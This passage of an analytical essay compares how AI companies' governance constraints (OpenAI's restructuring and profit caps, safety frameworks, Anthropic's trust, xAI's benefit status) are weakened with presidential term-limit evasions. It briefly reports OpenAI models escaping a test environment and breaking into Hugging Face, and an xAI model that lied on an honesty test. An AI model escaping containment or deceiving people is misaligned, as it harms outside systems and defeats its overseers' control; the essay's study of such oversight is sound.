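The warrant entitles the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* promises "significant additional equity" but does not give the number of shares.

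The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC comes from a separate security called Class N common stock. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board. Issuing ordinary shares to new investors doesn't weaken that control either.

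The Foundation's 26 percent stake still provides some protection. Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can help remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board can be removed this way in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26 percent, removing a director it supported would take about nine-tenths of the other shares. If it sold its whole stake, that would fall to two-thirds. The Foundation would choose the replacement in either case, but after a sale directors might become more cautious about annoying shareholders.

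The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several protections against another replacement. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its business, or create most kinds of new stock that could vote on directors. It also needs approval for charter changes that single out the Class N holder for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise", which is nearly the same wording that protected the Avatex shareholders.

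The weak point is the Foundation, whose board decides under the memorandum whether to give up the Class N stock. If an ordinary majority is enough, six of its eleven directors could end the arrangement, and nine of the eleven also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in Class N rights. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, though the memorandum doesn't explicitly list it. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the decision.

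The Foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

There is some evidence that the committee uses this power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more data. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. The power to halt releases could not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI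 had not yet released the models, but the committee's authority also covers safety practices during development.

### Was the public's claim traded for ordinary shares?

The case against the deal is largely financial. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps limited investors and staff to a combined total of about $272 billion. The nonprofit would have received everything above that, however valuable OpenAI became.

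The table compares that claim with 26 percent of the company. It assumes OpenAI pays out its entire value at once, and it leaves out the nonprofit's earlier 2 percent stake and the new warrant.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $228 billion | $130 billion |
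| $852 billion (June 2026) | $580 billion | $222 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares than with its old claim only if OpenAI is worth less than about $368 billion, and OpenAI was already worth more than that when the deal closed. This comparison probably understates the nonprofit's loss, because a valuation averages over good and bad outcomes, and the old claim would have paid most in the best ones.

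If the reported 20 percent increases applied to every cap, however, the total would have doubled to $544 billion in under four years, and the break-even point would have risen to about $735 billion. The nonprofit may have lost a large part of its claim through the 2023 rule change, before the restructuring began. The warrant could restore some of what it lost, but only if OpenAI's shares rise more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain considers the shares and warrant together unlikely to match the old claim.

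The cap was also meant to discourage enormous risks, which a shareholding cannot do. OpenAI presents the Foundation's new shares as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", but nobody's returns are capped now. The campaigners reasonably worry that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed over caution, but the old arrangement carried a similar danger, because the nonprofit's claim above the caps also paid out only after huge success.

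Supporters of the outcome compare it with OpenAI's first proposal, the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit running a large grants program with no say over safety. Two public officials instead secured sole power for the nonprofit over board appointments, a safety veto and written duties that a court can enforce. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls the result "a relative win on governance" and "an enormous loss on the profit caps". Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring throughout, describes the result as a substantial improvement on the original plan.

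The nonprofit's earlier control was also weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, but he soon returned after most of the company's 700 or so employees threatened within days to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. A narrower power that the board can use might protect the public better than complete control that fails the first time it is used. The shares, worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, also give the Foundation money it can start spending now, while the old claim might have paid nothing for decades.

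These readings conflict mainly because they compare the outcome with different starting points. The December plan was OpenAI's own proposal, so using it as the baseline rewards the company for having asked for too much. To judge whether the constraint survived, the outcome should be compared with the agreements investors signed in 2019, which put the mission ahead of their returns. Since then, the cap has disappeared and the nonprofit's control has shrunk from the whole business to appointments, safety and a list of major transactions.

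The supporters are right that some control remains because OpenAI gave way on the points the two attorneys general pressed. The terms the officials published cover control, safety and the mission, but don't limit investors' returns. California did make its decision conditional on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. The officials therefore seem to have treated the cap as property the nonprofit could exchange at a fair price, rather than as a safeguard worth keeping for its own sake.

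### The five questions applied to OpenAI

The cap and the nonprofit's control need separate answers, and so does the reported rule change of 2023.

| Question | 20% annual increases (reported in 2023) | End of the cap (2025) | New terms of control (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Investors | Investors and staff with shares, while the nonprofit gets money sooner | Shareholders, whose interests now count outside safety matters |
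| Timing | Two years before it took effect | As valuations rose and funding deadlines approached | Under the same deadlines |
| Independent consent | None known | Two attorneys general reviewed the deal and did not object | The same officials negotiated the terms |
| Replacement | None | Shares and a warrant, which limit nobody's returns | Narrower powers, written down more clearly |
| Notice | None from OpenAI | Almost six months, with reasons | Ten months, with a public revision |

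Rising valuations were bringing investors closer to their caps. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $30 billion, with returns capped at six times their investment, would reach the cap at a valuation of about $180 billion, ignoring later dilution. OpenAI's valuation passed that figure in early 2025.

OpenAI removed the caps for everyone, including people who had already accepted them. It could also have limited the change to new investors by selling them uncapped shares and leaving the existing caps in place, much as Bolivia once applied changes to the presidential term only to successors.

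The new terms of control are weaker than the old ones, but they are a legitimate change because officials independent of OpenAI could have refused them and used that power to win concessions. The end of the cap is harder to classify. OpenAI announced it and the attorneys general examined the price, so it looks more like a sale than an evasion. But the public cannot judge whether the price was fair while the size of the warrant remains secret, and no shareholding could replace the limit on investors' gains.

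If the reports from 2023 are accurate, the 20 percent increases come closest to evasion. They would have removed much of the cap's effect, with no known outside consent and no announcement. Drafters should therefore treat any formula that adjusts a cap as part of the cap, and require the same consent to change either one. Linking the adjustment to inflation would have preserved the cap's value without letting it grow faster than most investments.

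### xAI dropped its public benefit status quietly

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, but few outsiders noticed until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. During that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

xAI's change does worse than OpenAI's on the five questions. xAI removed a legal duty to consider the public without explaining why publicly, and no independent party is known to have agreed to the change or received anything in exchange. The timing is harder to judge because no particular decision is known to have been at stake.

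xAI met less resistance than OpenAI because it had no charity above it. Attorneys general supervise charitable assets, and a benefit corporation with ordinary shareholders usually has none. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders with a majority of a company's voting shares have been able to drop its benefit status since 2020, unless its charter requires more. Public benefit status on its own is therefore among the easiest constraints to replace. OpenAI Group's status is more secure because its mission clause can't change without the Foundation's approval.

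### The next time OpenAI rewrites its charter

OpenAI may soon replace its governing documents again. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that in June 2026 the company took a preliminary step toward selling shares to the public, without settling on a date for the offering. Companies commonly rewrite their charters before a public offering, as Anthropic did.

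In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an offering. The group had found no charter amendments since the restructuring and no sign that Class N had changed. The committee's rights are harder to check because they depend on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, an investor or journalist should compare its Class N terms with the California memorandum, line by line. If the new charter weakens those terms, the Foundation must have approved the change in writing and given California at least 21 days' notice. OpenAI should be able to produce both the approval and the notice.

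## Checking who decides what the words mean

Bolivia's 2009 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms and, unlike the constitutions of Peru and Côte d'Ivoire, explicitly counted terms served before it took effect. Evo Morales had been president since 2006 and won again in 2009, so his second term should have been his last. But in 2013 Bolivia's constitutional court let him run once more, reasoning that the new constitution had founded a new state and his first term belonged to the old one.

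Nobody had amended or replaced the text, so the next check on a constraint is to find out who has the final say on what it means, and who appoints that person or body.

### How Bolivia's limit disappeared and came back

Morales won a third term in 2014. In February 2016 he asked voters to change the constitution so he could seek a fourth, and about 51 percent refused. His party kept him as its candidate anyway. A group of its legislators then asked the constitutional court to strike down the limit, according to I-CONnect's *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime*. The judges unanimously did so in November 2017.

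Versteeg and colleagues explain that Bolivia's constitution ranks some human rights treaties above its own text. One of them, the American Convention on Human Rights, protects the right to take part in politics, and the court held that stopping a president from running again violated that right.

The court's other argument relied on the intentions of the constitution's drafters, which Bolivian judges must consider. Records showed that the drafters had first planned to allow unlimited re-election and had accepted a limit only as a compromise. The court concluded that unlimited re-election was their "real intention", although they had put term limits in four articles. By that logic, a court could ignore any clause that one side had conceded in a negotiation, including most useful constraints.

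Bolivians elect these judges, but two-thirds of the legislature must first approve each candidate. Because Morales's party dominated the legislature, voters could choose only among people it had accepted, so the elections did not guarantee the judges' independence.

Morales ran in 2019 and fled the country after a dispute over the results. That October, Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has the final say on what the American Convention means, whether unlimited re-election was a human right. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2021) answered that it was not. In its full opinion, the court added that states must prevent anyone from staying in power perpetually, and that majorities may not change the rules on access to power in ways that benefit whoever holds it and disadvantage political minorities.

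Bolivia's court followed this opinion in December 2023, reversing its 2017 ruling and barring Morales from the 2025 election, as MercoPress' *Bolivian court bans Evo from 2025 candidacy* (2023) reports. It reaffirmed the two-term limit in November 2024, according to JURIST's *Bolivia court bars discontinuous presidential terms to end Morales' election bid* (2024), and again in May 2025. The constitution's wording on re-election stayed the same throughout.

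| Year | The court's reading | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Morales's first term did not count | Morales, the sitting president |
| 2017 | No limit applied | Morales, the sitting president |
| 2023 | Two terms at most, even with a gap between them | Luis Arce, the sitting president and by then Morales's rival |

The 2023 ruling served the purpose of the limit far better than the one it overturned, and an international court's opinion supported it. But it also suited Arce, who was then president. LatinNews judged that he would gain the most from it, although he later decided not to run. Morales's supporters alleged that the judges had traded the ruling for longer terms of their own, according to International IDEA's *Protesters demand the resignation of Constitutional Court judges* (2024), but nobody has proved this.

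The later rulings also went further than the text clearly required. The text, as quoted by the Bolivian newspaper Correo del Sur, allows re-election once "de manera continua", or consecutively, which arguably leaves room for a former president to return after a break. So the Inter-American opinion probably helped by giving the judges a respectable reason to change course, but they used it only after Morales had lost control of the government.

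### Choosing the judges first

To remove a term limit by interpretation, a president mainly needs to control the court. Versteeg and colleagues point out that he doesn't have to be popular, win over a legislature or even have a sound legal argument.

The Honduran constitution allowed presidents one four-year term. In December 2012 congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. Hernández became president in 2014, and the next year the court, with its replacement judges, removed the limit. It argued in part that such a severe restriction was no longer proportionate because the country had held ten successful elections since adopting it. Hernández won a second term in 2017.

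El Salvador's legislature replaced all five constitutional judges on May 1, 2021, the day that President Nayib Bukele's party took control of it. Four months later, the new judges allowed Bukele to seek a second consecutive term, which several articles of the constitution forbade. The Inter-American Court had rejected the human rights argument against term limits in an opinion published only weeks earlier, but the judges relied instead on a new reading of the clause on who may be a candidate.

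Nicaragua's supreme court decided in 2009 that the constitution's general values outranked its specific rules. It reasoned that limiting the president's terms violated equality because legislators had no term limit. In Burundi, Pierre Nkurunziza argued that his first term didn't count because parliament had chosen him, and the limit covered only presidents elected directly by the public. That argument had some support in the clause's wording but little in its history. Burundi's constitutional court accepted it in 2015, shortly after the court's vice president fled the country, citing death threats.

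Making a limit harder to amend can increase the pressure on judges. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau warn that rigid limits may give presidents more reason to manipulate the courts. They think this makes the American two-term limit more vulnerable than most people assume. A drafter who strengthens an amendment clause should therefore take equal care over who interprets the rest of the document.

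A company's leaders may not need to capture an interpreter, because they may be the interpreter themselves.

### A duty that almost any decision satisfies

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance three sets of interests, but Delaware law doesn't rank or weight them. It treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested.

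Suppose a developer could earn $2 billion this quarter from a new model, but its testers want six more weeks to find out whether the model helps criminals write malicious software. The directors could justify releasing it now by citing customers who need it, medical researchers who will use it, and revenue that pays for safety work, or justify waiting by citing the possible victims of an attack. Either decision would probably satisfy the duty if the board had read the testers' report and discussed it. The law would catch a board that never considered the public or that took a bribe, but it wouldn't settle the choice that the charter was supposed to influence.

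The duty does protect directors who want to be cautious. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. The balancing duty thus allows directors to put the public first but puts little pressure on them to do so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned in 2024 that a benefit corporation could treat the public as a "mere pretext" while pursuing profit.

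Experts who spoke to Ortutay thought Anthropic's stock market filing left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also worried that people who work among others convinced that AI is good for humanity might not ask the right questions about it.

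At Anthropic, the board decides what the balance requires, so the people who choose the directors also determine who interprets it. One of the trustees' four choices needs additional approval, which Ortutay reports must come from a board committee the founders are expected to control. The founders can therefore influence who casts the deciding vote on what "benefit" means. A judge would consider the matter only if someone with the right to sue did so.

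### OpenAI's coding model and the phrase "in conjunction with"

Scaling policies are more specific than the balancing duty, but companies still have to interpret them. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which triggers extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

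Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without some of the required safeguards. The safeguards in question were those against misalignment, which are meant to protect against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

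The text supports much of the allegation. In a table of risks and responses, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires misalignment safeguards for the "large-scale internal deployment" of any model with High cybersecurity capability. Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff, so the alleged failure concerned the company's own use of the model more than its sale to customers. The table entry has no exception for models that cannot act on their own for long.

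OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, argues that the safeguard requirement had an implied exception. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the framework's table, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, not the one that lists the required safeguards.

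OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the safeguards exist to counter a risk that the framework describes as needing both abilities. But the framework's appendix makes this reading harder to accept. It lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" as one way for OpenAI to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. That option would have little point if models without autonomy were already exempt. The more natural reading is that OpenAI could rely on the model's limits but had to demonstrate them.

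That would have been difficult. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews activity afterward, would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report.

The critics therefore have the better reading of the text, but whether OpenAI broke the law remains unsettled. California's attorney general could ask a court to decide, but a representative would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

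OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group confirmed the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, but nobody outside the company has to approve the interpretation first. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, Gallagher objects that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

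A similar argument arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by producing, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack but conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, according to Nolan's July 2026 report for Fortune.

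The next month, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. It could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a newer model that was not involved in the attack. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. OpenAI can defend this under the framework, because the duty to halt ends once the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI also decides what that standard is and whether its safeguards meet it.

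Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a kind of interpretation, and the consequences of an unwelcome answer can influence the decision. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said the company's old scaling policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Even so, a drafter should expect this pressure and give the decision to someone who doesn't feel it.

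### Who could declare AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition once had large financial consequences because Microsoft, a major investor, had a license to use OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board alone decided when the company had achieved AGI. The exclusion was meant to keep an extremely powerful system out of a commercial partner's control.

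Economists could argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would have made the decision even though OpenAI was a party to the contract. By declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology.

The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than a phrase about human work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work a system can do. A company might earn that much from popular software that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI years before the technology could earn that much.

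In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This was an improvement, since neither company could settle the matter alone. But the companies did not explain in their announcement who would appoint the panel, which is what an outsider would most need to know. They also made the declaration matter less by agreeing that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would still stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified the declaration.

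OpenAI and Microsoft revised the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Microsoft's license still runs until 2032, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end the payments or the license. This spares the companies a fight over the definition, and they were entitled to make that bargain with each other. But the original exclusion also had a public purpose, and they removed the need for an interpreter by giving up that purpose.

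### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

American charities describe their missions in annual tax filings. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, it described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", leaving out both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

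A possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI simply updated the filing to match its usual wording. It has described its mission in nearly the same words as the new filing since it published its charter in 2018, and it used them again in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

The change almost certainly had no legal effect of its own. A charity's certificate of incorporation sets its legal purpose, and rewording a tax form does not amend that certificate. OpenAI's agreement with California also sets out safety duties separately, so they don't depend on the form's wording.

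Still, the wording of a mission matters when directors have to apply it, as OpenAI Group's directors must on safety and security questions. A director can argue that humanity will benefit from releasing a model quickly or from delaying it. The old description would have given a little more support to a director who wanted to wait.

### Rules, standards and a named interpreter

Lawyers distinguish rules, which are precise, from standards, which call for judgment. "No more than two terms" is a rule, and "balance the interests of shareholders and the public" is a standard. Rules make evasion easier to see, but they don't prevent it. Bolivia's limit was clear, and the court still removed it. The clarity was still of some use later, because opponents could explain in one sentence what the court had done. According to Correo del Sur, a later ruling confirming the restored limit cited the voters'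 refusal to change it in 2016.

The AI company xAI offers a similar example. In August 2025 it adopted a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI justified this by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the rule contained a number, outsiders could immediately see that the model exceeded it, but nobody could make xAI follow the rule. A later model scored 49 percent, which was just within the limit but hardly suggests an honest model.

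Standards adapt better than rules to things the drafter did not foresee, which is an advantage with technology that changes this fast, but they give more power to whoever applies them. A sensible drafter will use rules for whatever people can count, such as votes, dates and waiting periods, and standards for purposes that can't be expressed in numbers. Either way, the document should name an interpreter whom the company's leaders can't appoint or dismiss.

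It should also establish which reading applies while people disagree. If the stricter reading applies until the interpreter decides, the company has to comply first and argue afterward. Under such a clause, OpenAI would have had to put the disputed safeguards in place before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely among its own staff. The main objection is that a slow or overcautious interpreter could hold up a harmless product, so the clause needs a deadline for the decision.

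Suppose Harrow, the invented developer with a 90-day wait before release, offers its new model to 5,000 paying customers on day 20 and calls this a "preview". The policy could have defined release as any use by people outside the company, but Harrow's lawyers might then claim that customers who sign a testing agreement count as insiders. No definition will anticipate every such argument, so the policy could let the outside laboratory decide within ten working days what counts as a release, and bar customers from using the model until it does.

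## Checking who fills the oversight seats, and how soon

Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency in 2008 because the constitution allowed only two terms in a row. He backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office and, as Versteeg and colleagues note, could not have won without Putin's endorsement. Putin became prime minister, and observers thought he was still more powerful than Medvedev, pointing to the war with Georgia that summer and the financial crisis that followed. At the end of 2008, Russia extended future presidential terms from four years to six, and Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

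Putin had two advantages that most presidents who try the faithful agent route lack: the constitution let him return after a term away, and his successor, Medvedev, stayed loyal. Putin also led the party that held more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, while Medvedev had no following of his own.

Most attempts fail. The only other success Versteeg and colleagues found was in Azerbaijan, where Heydar Aliyev's son succeeded him in 2003. Heydar died less than two months later, so the case barely tested his son's loyalty.

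Some plans fail before the successor takes office. In 2002 Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, passed over senior members of his party for Uhuru Kenyatta, an inexperienced politician who he thought could "be guided". They left for the opposition, which won the election.

Other arrangements with a chosen successor collapse after the successor takes office. Before José Eduardo dos Santos stepped down as Angola's president in 2017, he chose his defense minister, João Lourenço, to succeed him. Dos Santos stayed on as party leader, and parliament passed a law protecting the heads of the army, police and intelligence services from dismissal for eight years. Lourenço replaced the police and military intelligence chiefs within months anyway. He also removed dos Santos's daughter from the state oil company and his son from the national investment fund. In Ecuador, Lenín Moreno similarly turned against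 his patron, Rafael Correa, and then blocked his re-election.

Lourenço could break with his patron because the presidency gave him real powers and nobody could easily remove him. An outgoing president wants to avoid such a break, but an oversight body should be designed to allow it, so that its members no longer need the person who appointed them.

### Kabila's extra two years

Joseph Kabila's second and last term as president of the Democratic Republic of Congo ended in December 2016, but the country had not held an election to replace him. The electoral commission said it needed more time to register voters. The constitutional court had ruled in May that Kabila could stay, because the constitution keeps a president in office until an elected successor takes over.

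Catholic bishops brokered an agreement to hold the election by the end of 2017. Early that year the budget minister said the country could not afford the $1.8 billion it would cost. The vote took place on December 30, 2018, two years late, and Kabila's preferred candidate lost. The official winner, Félix Tshisekedi, governed in coalition with Kabila's allies, then broke with them in 2020.

Versteeg and colleagues expect delaying elections to extend a leader's time in office by a couple of years at most, because leaders run out of excuses. The exception is Angola, where dos Santos used the aftermath of a civil war to postpone elections for about a decade. Kabila's case shows two things to look for in a company. The rule for when no successor had been chosen favored the incumbent, and the government that benefited from the delay also controlled the money needed to end it.

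To check an oversight body, a director or regulator should find out who picks its members, who can remove them, what they stand to lose by objecting, and what happens while a seat is empty. The director or regulator should consult the current list of members as well as the founding documents, because a well-designed board can still have half its seats vacant.

### Nine directors on both OpenAI boards

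In late 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company it controls. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Because the Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, these nine people largely decide whether they stay on the company's board. A majority of the Foundation's eleven-member board is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine to join them to remove a company director. The nine can pass any ordinary resolution without either of them.

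The Foundation's agreement with California gave it one year from October 2025 to add another director who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026 met this requirement about seven weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review published a year after the agreement, gives the verdict "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two finance executives who became directors in July, sit on both boards. The Foundation therefore gained two directors that summer who also sit on the company's board and one who does not. The agreement required a number of separate directors rather than a proportion, so OpenAI could comply while adding more people to both boards.

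The campaigners are right about the arithmetic, but they judge OpenAI a little too harshly. California could have demanded a majority of separate directors but settled for one more. OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone who knew nothing about the subject, but it chose a specialist. The deadline worked well because it made a vacancy visible and gave the attorney general something definite to enforce.

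There is a reasonable case for having the same people on both boards. Directors of the company hear about incidents and launch plans directly, while a separate board depends on what managers choose to send it. A single group can also make urgent decisions without waiting for a second group to catch up. Shared membership makes it clear who is responsible for the mission, since boards with different members could blame each other when something went wrong. This fits OpenAI's account of its structure, in which the mission and commercial success are supposed to advance together.

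OpenAI has also acted as though too much overlap would be a problem. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Kolter's separate position and Christiano's role as steps to reduce it. Christiano attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer, which weakens the argument from information because he can hear what the directors hear without becoming one. Speed is a better argument for overlap, but mainly in emergencies. It is weak when the Foundation is deciding whether to give up some of its own powers, which should rarely be urgent.

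The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The company's directors must set shareholders' interests aside on safety matters, but this legal duty does not remove their personal interests. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several. Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director of both boards, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs one of OpenAI's commercial partners.

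This means that some of the people who could slow OpenAI down would probably lose money if they did, though it doesn't prove that any director has voted for private gain. A drafter who wants to keep the benefits of overlap could let only the separate directors vote on any reduction in the nonprofit's powers. Two are too few, because one resignation would leave the decision to a single person, so four or five would be safer.

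### How Anthropic's trustees are chosen

Anthropic's leaders picked the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

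The trustees now choose their own successors. Anthropic (2026) said in January that they did so "in consultation with Anthropic". According to Zinner, by the time the company sold shares to the public in November, the trustees chose successors by majority vote and had to notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it lets the committee object privately before a candidate is announced.

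Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and its president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to keep executives off such committees, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors, as the trust does at Anthropic. Reuters reported, in a story carried by KSL, that Anthropic is using this exemption to seat her. The trust's power to elect most directors, which was created to check the company's leaders, has therefore also let one of them hear in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint.

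Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does little work, but also one who causes trouble. A single longer term would better protect a troublesome trustee, much as long terms protect judges in many countries.

The trustees are in a better position than OpenAI's directors in one respect, because Anthropic (2026) bars them from owning its shares, but they can still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But other trustees now know that Anthropic hires from the trust, and a highly paid job can influence people as much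 as shares do. Making trustees wait two years before they could work for the company would deal with most of this problem, though it would put off some good candidates.

People chosen by insiders can still act independently, as Lourenço did after dos Santos chose him. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had all joined the board while he was one of the organization's leaders. Being chosen by insiders is a reason to examine a member's decisions more closely. The best evidence of independence is a decision that went against the company's interests, and outsiders can see such decisions only if the oversight body publishes them.

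The comparison with presidents is also limited in the other direction, because a trustee who becomes independent lacks the army and police force that Lourenço had. The trustee has only the powers in the trust's documents, and needs at least one or two colleagues to agree before using most of them.

### Anthropic's empty seats

The trust is supposed to have five members. Based on Anthropic's announcements and the changes that AI Lab Watch and Kahn report, it appears to have been at least one short since December 2023.

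| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First five trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

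Matheny and Christiano both left to avoid conflicts with other work, in Christiano's case a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's trustees were to replace them "in due course" and took more than a year to do so.

The trust was designed to rely on the judgment of five members. Whenever it has had only three, two of them could have decided by majority who would join them and who would fill the trust's seats on the board, unless the unpublished trust agreement requires more votes. They may well have chosen carefully.

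The vacancies have also changed the kind of expertise on the trust. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields in its stock market filing. The four trustees in office in November were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Unlike Christiano, none of them had made a career in AI safety research. This somewhat supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust is better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

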